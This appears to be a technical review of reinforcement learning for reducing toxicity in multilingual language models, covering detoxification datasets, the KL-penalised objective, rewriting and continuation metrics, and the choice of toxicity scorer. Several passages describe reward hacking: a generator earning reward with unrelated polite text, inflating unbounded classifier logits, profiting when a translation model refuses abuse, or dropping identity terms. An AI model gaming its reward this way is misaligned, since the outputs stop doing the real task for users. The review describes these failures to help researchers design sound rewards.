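# Reinforcement learning for reducing toxicity across languages: methods, reward design and reward hacking

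## What is trained, and the terms needed to follow it

In research on language models, toxic language means rude, insulting, hateful or threatening text, as judged by people or by a classifier trained on their judgements. Language models learn from web text and reproduce some of the abuse in it. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists several ways to reduce this: data filtering, supervised and preference-based tuning, steering the model while it writes, editing its internal representations, and separate guardrail models. Reinforcement learning is a form of tuning in which a model writes outputs, a scoring program gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

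### Rewriting and continuing

Researchers apply this method to two tasks. In the rewriting task, the model receives a toxic sentence and must return a non-toxic one with the same meaning. *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "so why would anyone believe this moron?", in which a worker replaced "this moron" with "this person".

In the continuation task, the model receives an opening or a question and must continue from it without producing toxic text. Given "The waiter brought the wrong dish again, so she told him", a model might write that she didn't mind, or write an insult. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, collected 100,000 English sentence openings from web text and sampled 25 continuations of each from several models. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic openings.

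A reward that works for continuation can fail badly in rewriting, because a rewrite must also preserve the meaning of its source text. Rewarding only the probability that the output is non-toxic is a reasonable start for continuation, but "Have a pleasant afternoon" would then score perfectly as a rewrite of any insult. Subtler failures occur in practice. Logacheva and colleagues tested an older system that reversed the meaning of "your types of examples are idiotic", turning it into a polite, grammatical sentence that called the examples very interesting.

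A reward designed for rewriting can fail on continuation. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use an English rewriting reward that adds the output's non-toxicity to its similarity to the input. In continuation, the similarity term would rise whenever the model repeated the prompt, so it would reward abuse when the prompt was abusive. Continuation needs some other check on usefulness, since very short answers leave little room for toxic content. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) suspected that short answers explained the low toxicity of the small model bloomz-560m. It had the lowest toxicity of the multilingual models they compared but averaged 96 characters per completion, against 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

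The two tasks also use different definitions of toxicity. The main multilingual rewriting datasets contain only explicit toxicity, meaning obscene or rude words in a message that someone could express neutrally. Continuation studies mostly rely on Perspective API, a scoring service that defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Sarcasm or a politely worded slight could meet only the second definition.

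### Why reinforcement learning

The obvious way to teach a model to rewrite toxic text is to train it on toxic sentences paired with neutral versions. Such parallel pairs rarely occur naturally, so people have to write them. Logacheva and colleagues had crowd workers rewrite English comments while other workers checked that the rewrites kept the meaning and removed the offence. Of 21,000 toxic sentences, 12,610 received an accepted rewrite. Some of the others had no neutral version because the insult was what they meant to convey, as in "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?"

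*MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) repeated the procedure in Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) added German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese, and compiled 1,000 pairs in each of nine languages. The PAN 2024 shared task, a public competition in detoxification, used this dataset. *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) used open-source language models to write the neutral versions instead.

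| Corpus | Language | Toxic sentences | Rewrites | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | English | 12,610 | 20,437 | Crowd workers |
| MultiParaDetox | Russian | 8,500 | 11,200 | Crowd workers |
| MultiParaDetox | Ukrainian | 2,122 | 4,661 | Crowd workers |
| MultiParaDetox | Spanish | 337 | 565 | Crowd workers |
| Nine-language set (PAN 2024) | English, Russian, Ukrainian, Spanish | 1,000 pairs each | (400 train, 600 test) | Crowd workers |
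| Nine-language set (PAN 2024) | German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic, Chinese | 1,000 pairs each | (400 train, 600 test) | Native speakers |
| SynthDetoxM | German, Spanish, French, Russian | 4,000 pairs each | (synthetic) | Language models |

The counts in these rows should not be added up, because the nine-language set draws on the earlier corpora. The source for the Russian row is also inconsistent, since the paper gives 1.83 rewrites per sentence, which would make about 15,600 in total rather than 11,200. Moskovskiy and colleagues call the nine-language set "MultiParaDetox", so readers need to check which corpus that name refers to.

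Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. The English corpus cost about $812 and the Ukrainian one $849. Fluent workers and suitable sentences are harder to find. Only 1,103 of 3,521 toxic German sentences could be rewritten, and 1,007 of 2,328 in Hindi. (Chinese did better, at 1,000 of 1,380, but the researchers had already filtered those candidates by length and by their share of toxic words, so the gap says little about the languages.)

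Translated English pairs are a poor substitute for native ones. Dementieva and colleagues fine-tuned mBART once on translated pairs and once on native pairs. A classifier classified 45% of the Russian outputs as non-toxic after training on translations, compared with 77% after training on native pairs. The figures were 51% and 76% for Ukrainian, and 41% and 58% for Spanish. They attribute the gap to the many toxic expressions in each language that have no direct English counterpart.

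Toxic sentences without rewrites are easier to get than pairs, since people have been labelling them for years to train classifiers. Moskovskiy and colleagues extracted 15,697 Russian, 5,826 Spanish, 4,946 German and 4,310 French sentences from such collections. Supervised training on pairs cannot use these sentences until somebody rewrites them, but reinforcement learning can, because it needs only a program that scores whatever the model writes.

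Yu and colleagues built their English system on this argument. They fine-tuned a model on a filtered 20% of the ParaDetox training pairs to teach it the task, then trained it by reinforcement learning on toxic sentences alone. They call the second stage annotation-free, which slightly overstates the case. Its toxic inputs were ParaDetox training sentences, which crowd workers had already shown could be rewritten. The classifier inside the reward also came from the training set, so it presumably learned what non-toxic text looks like from the human rewrites. Someone starting from raw Amharic comments would have neither the pre-screened inputs nor the human rewrites.

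A small set of training pairs may be enough, at least in English. Logacheva and colleagues found that 1,000 training samples gave a joint quality score of 0.62, against 0.68 for the full corpus, and concluded that 1,000 were enough. Nine languages now have nearly half that many human training pairs. The need for more is clearest in the languages that have none. The 2025 edition of the PAN task covered 15 languages, and Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, had to machine-translate their training pairs for Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English).

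The argument is simpler for continuation, because a prompt has no single right ending to copy but a scorer can rate any ending. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) is an early example of using reinforcement learning for this task. Its method produced less toxic text than the original GPT-2 and three other detoxification methods on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts.

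### The objective

The generator is the model being trained. Reinforcement learning papers call it the policy, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over all possible outputs y for an input x. The toxicity scorer is the classifier, service or judge model that gives a text a toxicity score. The reward R(x, y) is the number that training is meant to increase, and it usually combines the toxicity score with other terms. For example, Yu and colleagues multiply the probability that the output is non-toxic by a weight λ, then add the output's similarity to the input.

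Chasing the reward alone is risky, because a classifier is only reliable on text that resembles its training data, and a generator can wander far from that. Training therefore keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charges the generator for drifting away from it. That charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The shared objective is to find the generator that maximises

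$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term says: draw an input x from the training set D, let the generator write an output y, score it, and average over many draws. In the second term π_ref is the reference model, and the KL divergence is the average, over outputs the generator writes, of

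$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two models' output probabilities match exactly, and it grows as the generator shifts towards outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this drift.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain rewrite a probability of 0.005, and training has raised the generator's probability for it to 0.02. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.14, which reduces a reward of 1.70 to 1.56. With β at 1, the same reward falls to 0.31, so training does little to move the generator away from the reference model. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so doubling every reward in effect halves β.

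The choice of reference model also matters. Yu and colleagues use the checkpoint from the end of their supervised stage, so the penalty keeps the generator close to a model that can already rewrite. But if that model writes clumsy Tatar, staying close to it means writing clumsy Tatar too. The usual algorithms for this objective are PPO and GRPO, which differ mainly in how they determine whether an output did better than expected.

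### Metrics for rewriting

Researchers score rewrites on three measures. Style transfer accuracy (STA) is a classifier's rating of how non-toxic the output is, given as either a yes-or-no label or a probability. Similarity (SIM) measures how much of the source's meaning the output keeps. A separate model turns the two texts into vectors, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the texts mean the same thing. Fluency (FL) is defined differently from paper to paper.

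- In ParaDetox and in the work of Yu and colleagues, FL is the verdict of a classifier trained to recognise acceptable English grammar.
- Dementieva and colleagues, in MultiParaDetox, compare how predictable the output is to a language model with how predictable the input was.
- In 2024 PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* used ChrF, the overlap in short character sequences between the output and a human reference.
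- In 2025 PAN replaced ChrF with xCOMET, a learned quality model.

ChrF marks down a good rewrite that happens to use other words than the reference, which a grammar classifier would not do.

The joint score J multiplies the three for each sentence and then averages over the n test sentences:

$$J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{STA}_i\cdot\mathrm{SIM}_i\cdot\mathrm{FL}_i$$

If "this person" replaces the insult in the "moron" sentence, the output might score 0.95 for non-toxicity and 0.85 for similarity. If its grammar is acceptable, FL is 1 and J = 0.95 × 0.85 × 1 ≈ 0.81. If FL is measured by ChrF instead, with an overlap of 0.60, J for the same output drops to 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 0.48. Because the three scores are multiplied, one low score is enough to make J low. An unchanged copy of the original sentence might get 0.02 × 1 × 1 = 0.02, and a pleasant but unrelated sentence might get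 0.99 × 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.10.

J multiplies the three scores for each sentence and then averages the products, which can give a different result from multiplying the average scores. For a fine-tuned T5 model, Yu and colleagues report average STA, SIM and FL of 0.627, 0.886 and 0.883. The product of these averages is 0.491, but the reported J is 0.469 because low scores on different measures tended to fall on different sentences.

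For the 2025 edition, PAN also changed the other two scales. SIM became 40% similarity to the input and 60% similarity to the human reference. STA became the average of the classifier's probability and a term comparing the output with human rewrites. As Dang and D'Elia print it, the comparison gives credit when the output scores as more toxic than a human reference. This contradicts their description and looks like a slip, so anyone who uses the formula in a reward should check its direction. Because the scales changed, J scores from 2024 and 2025 are not comparable.

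A useless system can also get a high J. Dementieva and colleagues prompted LLaMa, without further training, to rewrite Spanish insults, and described the content of its output as random. Its SIM was only 0.284, but its STA was 0.949 and its FL was perfect, so its J was 0.269, higher than that of both the model fine-tuned on Spanish pairs (0.239) and the human references (0.224).

### Metrics for continuation

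The two most common measures both use k sampled continuations per prompt, each scored for toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If a prompt's three continuations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the prompt contributes 0.7 to the first measure and counts as a failure in the second.

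Both measures rise with k, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out, and papers use different values of k. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations and Jain and colleagues drew 10. If each continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, independently of the others, the same model has a toxicity probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, with 10 samples and 72% with 25.

Jain and colleagues also report average toxicity, the mean over all continuations, which can rank models in the opposite order from toxicity probability. In the languages with the most data, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a higher average toxicity than the open model Aya101 (0.197 against 0.179) but a lower toxicity probability (0.264 against 0.340).

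### What several languages add

All of these numbers depend on a toxicity scorer, and scorers are less accurate in some languages than in others. The human rewrites can be used to test them, because crowd workers had already confirmed that the rewrites were not offensive. The English classifier in ParaDetox classified 96% of them as non-toxic. MultiParaDetox used a different classifier for each language, and the rates were 87% for Ukrainian, 86% for Russian and 65% for Spanish. If that Spanish classifier were the reward, a generator that wrote exactly as the Spanish workers did would be penalised on about a third of its sentences, and training would push it to write differently. The Russian classifier also made the opposite error, classifying 24% of the toxic originals as non-toxic.

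For French, Moskovskiy and colleagues could not use their usual classifier and switched to Perspective API. They set their filtering threshold at 0.5 for Russian, 0.3 for German and Spanish, and 0.25 for French, which suggests that the same score does not mean the same thing in each language.

Jain and colleagues found that average toxicity rose as a language's resources fell, from 0.179 to 0.212 for Aya101. Models probably are worse in languages they have seen less of. But Perspective API scored every language, so some of the difference could come from the scorer, which makes languages harder to compare.

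People also mix languages within a sentence (code-switching) and write one language in the script of another. Dan and colleagues report that both habits can weaken toxicity detectors. Hinglish, for example, is normally written in Latin letters. Dang and D'Elia removed every Hinglish training pair containing a character of Devanagari, the standard Hindi script, partly because such text blurs the line between Hinglish and Hindi. This keeps the training data clean, but real users can still mix the two scripts.

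Generators also mix languages. Moskovskiy and colleagues noticed that Qwen 2.5 occasionally inserted Chinese into its rewrites of sentences in European languages, although the prompt asked for the source language. STA and SIM do not reliably catch this. LaBSE, the usual embedding model for multilingual SIM, is designed to give translations similar embeddings, so an answer in the wrong language can still get a high SIM score.

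Communities also disagree about what is offensive. A word may be a slur from a stranger but ordinary among friends, or harmless in one dialect and rude in another. Even in English, Gehman and colleagues cite research in which detectors overestimated the toxicity of African American English and of plain statements such as "I'm a gay man". Some ParaDetox annotators replaced neutral words like "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, and a reward built on such judgements would train the generator to avoid the subject. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) report that English benchmarks translated into other languages miss harms rooted in the local culture.

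## Choosing a toxicity scorer that works in every language

During training, the scorer rates every text the generator writes, so it has to be fast as well as accurate. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, the early GPT-2 experiment, lists 150,000 training episodes in its settings. Each episode needed two scores, one for a randomly sampled continuation and one for the model's most probable continuation, which served as a baseline. At a tenth of a second per score, computing all 300,000 scores one after another would take more than eight hours.

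Five kinds of scorer could rate toxicity across languages: a hosted service such as Perspective API, a locally run multilingual classifier, a translation system followed by an English classifier, a guard model, and a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. Researchers mostly compare them by AUC and F1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic texts that are flagged, and it depends on the score threshold for flagging a text. AUC is more useful for choosing a reward, because reinforcement learning depends on which outputs score higher than others.

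### Perspective API and its closure

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017, and it became the standard toxicity scorer in research. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. They attribute its success partly to convenience, since it was free, covered 18 languages and returned scores in about 100 milliseconds.

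Perspective also does well on short, openly toxic text. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, ran it on RTP-LX, a set of short prompts adapted by people into 28 languages and labelled for harm by native speakers. Its F1 was 97 in English and 82 on the multilingual part. An average like that can hide very large errors. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi term of abuse that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97, and a study in which German text scored as more toxic than comparable text from elsewhere. With Perspective as the reward, a generator could use that Hindi word with almost no penalty but would be penalised for writing ordinary German.

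The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit Jigsaw did not document. The average GPT-3.5 completion in PolygloToxicityPrompts was slightly longer, so its end would have gone unscored.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for larger quotas in February 2026 and offers no direct migration support. A training project that starts now therefore has little reason to build on the service.

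Perspective results were hard to repeat long before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so the same text could get a different score a year later. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity part of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite. In reinforcement learning, an unannounced update during a run would change the reward, and the researcher might mistake the effect for progress.

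After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score new text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts. Researchers can use this archive to check old results, but it doesn't give them Perspective scores for a new generator's outputs. A classifier trained on the archive to imitate Perspective would also reproduce its errors, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only for historical comparison. For new work, they advise human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with fixed versions. OpenAI's free moderation service would again make researchers dependent on a company's hosted model, which OpenAI can change while keeping the same public name.

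### Classifiers that run locally

The obvious replacement is a classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder (a model that turns text into vectors instead of writing more text) pretrained on about 100 languages. Developers add an output layer and fine-tune the model on comments that people labelled toxic or non-toxic. One such classifier, trained on data from the TextDetox competition at PAN 2024, covers the competition's nine languages. Another, from the Detoxify project, covers English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish. Scoring takes one pass through a model much smaller than most generators, and the model stays the same until the researcher replaces it.

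*Translate, then Detect* (Bell et al., 2025) tested both, along with several other classifiers, on human-labelled text in 17 languages. It also tested translating each text into English and classifying the translation. The table gives the best AUC for each approach. "Matched" means the classifier's training data came from the same source as the test data.

| Language | Direct, matched | Direct, unmatched | Translated into English |
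|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Arabic (Levantine) | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese (Brazilian) | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu | – | 0.38 to 0.46 | 0.44 to 0.49 |

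XLM-RoBERTa classifiers produced the matched results for Amharic, French, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and the unmatched ones for Arabic, Portuguese and Spanish. Other models produced the rest.

A classifier can be much less accurate on text from an unfamiliar source. Detoxify supports both Turkish and Portuguese, but it scored 0.94 on Turkish comments from its own data collection and only 0.69 on Brazilian social media posts. A generator's outputs are also unfamiliar text, so a classifier's score on text from other sources is probably the better guide to how it would behave as a reward.

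On that comparison, Bell and colleagues report that translation beat unmatched classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. But four of those wins are in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where both approaches did worse than guessing. When every system scores below 0.5, it makes sense to check the labels first. A working classifier would score below 0.5 if someone had swapped "toxic" and "non-toxic" in the data, and five of the six languages in the bottom row come from the same dataset. Whatever the cause, the scores in that row don't help in choosing a method. Without them, translation won in nine of ten languages.

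That still favors translation somewhat. Bell and colleagues took the best of many combinations of translator and English classifier, which gave translation more chances to win. The Ukrainian test set comes from the TextDetox data, yet the results include no matched score from the XLM-RoBERTa classifier trained on that data, so 0.64 may not be the best score direct classification can reach. The Amharic score of 0.99 is also hard to believe, because Amharic had the least web text of the 17 languages and translation helped more in languages with more text in the same experiments.

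Another drawback of translation is that a system has to translate every output in full before scoring it. GPT-4o was the best translator in nine of the eleven languages with usable results, and using it would mean a paid call for each output during training.

Translation models can also refuse toxic input, as Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with safety training, did for some of the toxic texts. In content moderation, refusals leave gaps in coverage, but in a reward they could do much more harm. If the translation model responds to abuse with a polite refusal, the English classifier scores the refusal, and the generator gets a near-maximum reward for the abuse. Fine-tuning Llama on translation data reduced refusals in every language, but improved AUC in only 11 of 17, mostly those with plenty of data. A training pipeline should at least detect refusals and leave those outputs unscored. Even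 when a model does translate the text, it can soften an insult or add one, and Dan and colleagues warn against treating translation as a neutral preprocessing step.

### Guard models and judges

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label user requests and model responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard officially covers eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classifiers for Polish. PolyGuard covers 17, and the Qwen Team (2025) claims in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects. The models in the PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard families have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and write a short verdict for each text, so they are slower than an encoder but usually need much less compute than a large judge.

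*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes another guardrail system, lists F1 scores on the RTP-LX prompts:

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Spanish | Russian | Arabic | Indonesian | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.0 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 93.9 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 63.9 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 75.8 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 51.6 |
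| Qwen3Guard (4B, strict) | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.9 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |

These figures are second-hand, and the source gives two different sets of scores under one label for the smallest Qwen3Guard, so small differences mean little, but large ones are still informative. WildGuard does very well in English and very badly in Arabic, so its problem is the language. Llama Guard does equally badly in every language, including English, so the cause is more likely its definition of toxicity. Its developers trained it to catch categories of dangerous content, and a crude insult may not belong to any of them. In two other datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught 9.6% of toxic texts in Ukrainian and 11.5% in Thai, although Thai is one of the eight languages it supports.

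Qwen3Guard is the strongest of these on toxicity, but its definition of unsafe content is also very broad. It groups insults, threats and offensive language with stereotypes, defamation and extremism in a class called "unethical acts", and has separate classes for crime, sexual content, copyright and other matters. Suppose the sentence to rewrite is "Tell that idiot where he can buy stolen phones." Removing "that idiot" removes the toxicity, but the output could still count as unsafe because it mentions buying stolen phones. The generator could then earn the reward only by changing the subject.

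Most of Qwen3Guard's training data comes from a few of its 119 languages. Chinese and English make up 49% of the data, and 13 languages together make up 94%. In most of the others, the model presumably relies on what its base model learned in general pretraining. PolyGuard's weakness is its heavy reliance on translated data, which *PL-Guard* also points out. Of its 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million are machine translations of an English dataset. Human annotators rated the translations at 81 out of 100 on average, and the safety labels almost always still applied after translation. But translated data lacks the insults that have no English counterpart.

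The Qwen Team used the guard model Qwen3Guard as a reward signal in reinforcement learning and reports that it made a model substantially safer while keeping it helpful. This result supports using Qwen3Guard for general safety training, but it is weaker evidence for rewriting, where the scorer has to tell a rude sentence from a slightly less rude one.

The last option is to prompt an ordinary language model to judge each output. This needs no labelled data, and the prompt can define toxicity exactly as the project requires. Bell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge and found that translation followed by an ordinary classifier was more accurate in six of seven languages with little data. But they tested only this one small model, with a single prompt and no examples, so the result is weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. Larger models can do better. The Qwen Team labelled much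 of its training data by combining votes from several large Qwen models, and reports an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled check set. That score is for broad safety levels and is not broken down by language.

A large judge is the most expensive scorer to call hundreds of thousands of times, and its scores depend on the prompt's wording. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ask anyone who uses a judge to publish its settings and system prompt. One reasonable compromise is to score every output with a cheap classifier and use a large judge only to check a sample.

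### Which number to use as the reward

Most classifiers compute two raw scores, or logits, one for "non-toxic" and one for "toxic". A standard formula turns them into the probability that the text is non-toxic:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad m=z_{\text{non-toxic}}-z_{\text{toxic}}$$

The margin m can be any number, but p can only lie between 0 and 1, and it flattens out at both ends.

| Margin m | Probability p | Gain in p over the row above |
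|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.453 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.045 |

Suppose the generator receives a very abusive sentence and removes the worst slur but leaves a milder insult, which might raise the margin from −6 to −3. If the reward is the probability, it rises by only 0.045, and a small loss of similarity to the source could cancel that gain. If the reward is the margin, it rises by 3, as much as for any other step in the table. The probability therefore mostly rewards crossing the boundary between toxic and non-toxic, while the margin also rewards partial progress.

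A drawback of the logit is that it has no upper bound. Text with a margin of 3 is already fine, but the generator can raise the margin to 6 and gain another 3 points, perhaps by adding pleasantries or dropping a legitimate criticism. If the reward also includes a similarity score between 0 and 1, the toxicity term will outweigh it.

Yu and colleagues use a probability for their English system. *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy, 2024) instead uses the raw "non-toxic" score from an XLM-RoBERTa classifier to train English and Russian rewriting. Its example scores are +3.5 for a non-toxic text and −2.8 for a toxic one.

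Using the non-toxic logit alone as the reward, instead of the margin between the two logits, can also give different rewards to outputs with the same probability of being toxic. For example, an output with logits of 3.5 for non-toxic and −3.0 for toxic has a margin of 6.5, as does one with logits of 4.5 and −2.0. The classifier therefore gives both outputs the same probability, but the second would earn one more point of reward. Using the margin avoids this. Capping it, for example at 3, would still reward partial progress but remove the incentive to keep increasing the margin once the text is acceptable.

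Guard models and judges usually return a label. Labels such as Qwen3Guard's "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" could become rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, but then all outputs with the same label earn the same toxicity reward, and training can't favour the least toxic of them. With an open-weight guard model or judge, researchers can get a finer scale by using the probability it assigns to "safe" as its next word.

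None of these scores measures how offensive a text is. A Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text is twice as offensive as one scoring 0.4. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a test set that was half toxic, unlike almost any real collection of text.

### Identity terms and dialect

Many scorers treat the name of a group as evidence of toxicity. The usual explanation is that the names of frequently attacked groups appear in many abusive comments, so a classifier learns to associate the names with abuse. Hartmann and colleagues collect findings that Perspective too often flagged LGBTQ content, reclaimed slurs and African American English. They also cite work in which it labelled counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) as hateful. Perspective also missed hate that needs background knowledge to understand, and it detected too little of the hate aimed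 at marginalised groups, so these groups got more false alarms and less protection.

Self-hosted classifiers have this problem too. Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

Using such a scorer as the reward passes its bias on to the generator. If "My gay neighbour complained about the noise" scores as more toxic than "My neighbour complained about the noise", training will gradually teach the generator to leave out the word "gay". Two studies from 2021, which *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* cites as its motivation, found that detoxification made models worse at handling text by and about marginalised groups. Developers have also used Perspective to filter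 pretraining data, so the starting model may already have been trained on too little text in the dialects that the scorer then penalises.

In that 2022 paper, Faal, Schmitt and Yu presented Reinforce-Detoxify, an early attempt to fix the problem in the reward model itself. They used 1.8 million English comments from a Jigsaw dataset in which people had labelled toxicity and, for about 405,000 comments, any identity groups mentioned. From these labels they made six classification tasks: detecting toxicity, classifying its type (threat, insult and so on), and four separate tasks for identifying any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation mentioned. A single BERT encoder served all six tasks, with a separate output layer for each. They trained it on the five harder tasks for two epochs, then on all six for three more.

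Requiring the model to recognise "Muslim" as a religion and "idiot" as an insult is meant to make it less likely to confuse the two. The reward used only the toxicity output, and was positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text. Training subtracted a KL penalty from this reward.

The six-task model was a better classifier than one trained on toxicity alone, with precision rising from 0.83 to 0.89 and recall from 0.71 to 0.90. The GPT-2 model trained with it also wrote much less toxic text about identity groups. The researchers measured toxicity probability with 20 continuations per prompt, using prompts from BOLD, a set of English sentence openings about different groups.

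| Prompts about | Original GPT-2 | After Reinforce-Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 2.0% |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| Women | 52.5% | 2.2% |
| Men | 43.4% | 2.0% |
| Religious groups | 45.3% | 2.0% |

The gap between prompts about African Americans and European Americans disappeared. These results are impressive, but they don't quite establish that the reward model was less biased. Faal and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for each identity group, which would test this directly. They compare the two classifiers but not two generators trained with them, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra tasks. Perspective, which scored the continuations, also had an identity bias of its own. A generator that changed the subject whenever an identity group came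 up would do well on all of these measures. The one warning sign is that perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, rose from 71 to 95 on the religious prompts but changed much less on the others.

Faal and colleagues also left borderline comments out of the toxicity task, which is a drawback because many rewrites probably fall in the same range. Each comment's toxicity label was the fraction of raters who found it toxic. They kept comments with a fraction of 0.5 or more as toxic and those with exactly 0 as non-toxic. This excluded nearly 400,000 comments, about 22% of the total, that some raters but fewer than half had found toxic.

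Later work proposes ways to handle these disputed cases. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a score should reflect how much people agree, and that developers should disclose who the annotators were so that others can trace a bias to its source. They also want scorers to consider who is speaking and to whom, because without that context a reclaimed slur looks the same as an attack. The Qwen Team partly addresses disagreement with a "controversial" label. The team trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier and applied the label where the two disagreed, though disagreement between two models is not the same as disagreement between communities. The team also generated safe and unsafe requests with nearly the same wording, such as one about making a cake and one about making a bomb, so that the model couldn't rely on surface features. Developers could build similar pairs for identity terms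 in each language, covering the groups that its speakers insult.

### Testing a scorer before training

Choosing a scorer for a particular language takes a small test in that language, because published averages can't settle the choice. The test uses sentences that native speakers have written or collected in the language, not translations from English. Some should be outputs from the generator before RL training, because the scorer will have to rate text like that. Three native speakers then label each sentence without seeing the scores.

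Around 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic sentences per language would be a sensible minimum for testing a scorer. If a scorer wrongly flags 10 of 200 non-toxic sentences, its true error rate on such sentences is probably between 3% and 9%. With 3 errors in 50 sentences, the range would be 2% to 16%. Recording how often the annotators disagree is also useful, because disagreement limits how closely any scorer can match their labels. When Kumar and colleagues had three people label each text as harmful or safe, agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

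The team should report false negatives (toxic texts that score as harmless) and false positives (harmless texts that score as toxic) separately. False negatives matter most when the scorer supplies the reward, because training makes any text that earns a high reward more common, including abuse that the scorer misses. False positives teach the generator to avoid acceptable language, so the non-toxic half of the set should include difficult cases: plain statements about identity, dialect, harmless swearing, replies that quote an insult to object to it, and blunt but civil criticism. Multilingual HateCheck, a collection of such tests for hate speech, covers ten languages and is a good starting point. For identity terms, the simplest check is to swap one group for another in the same sentence and see whether the score changes.

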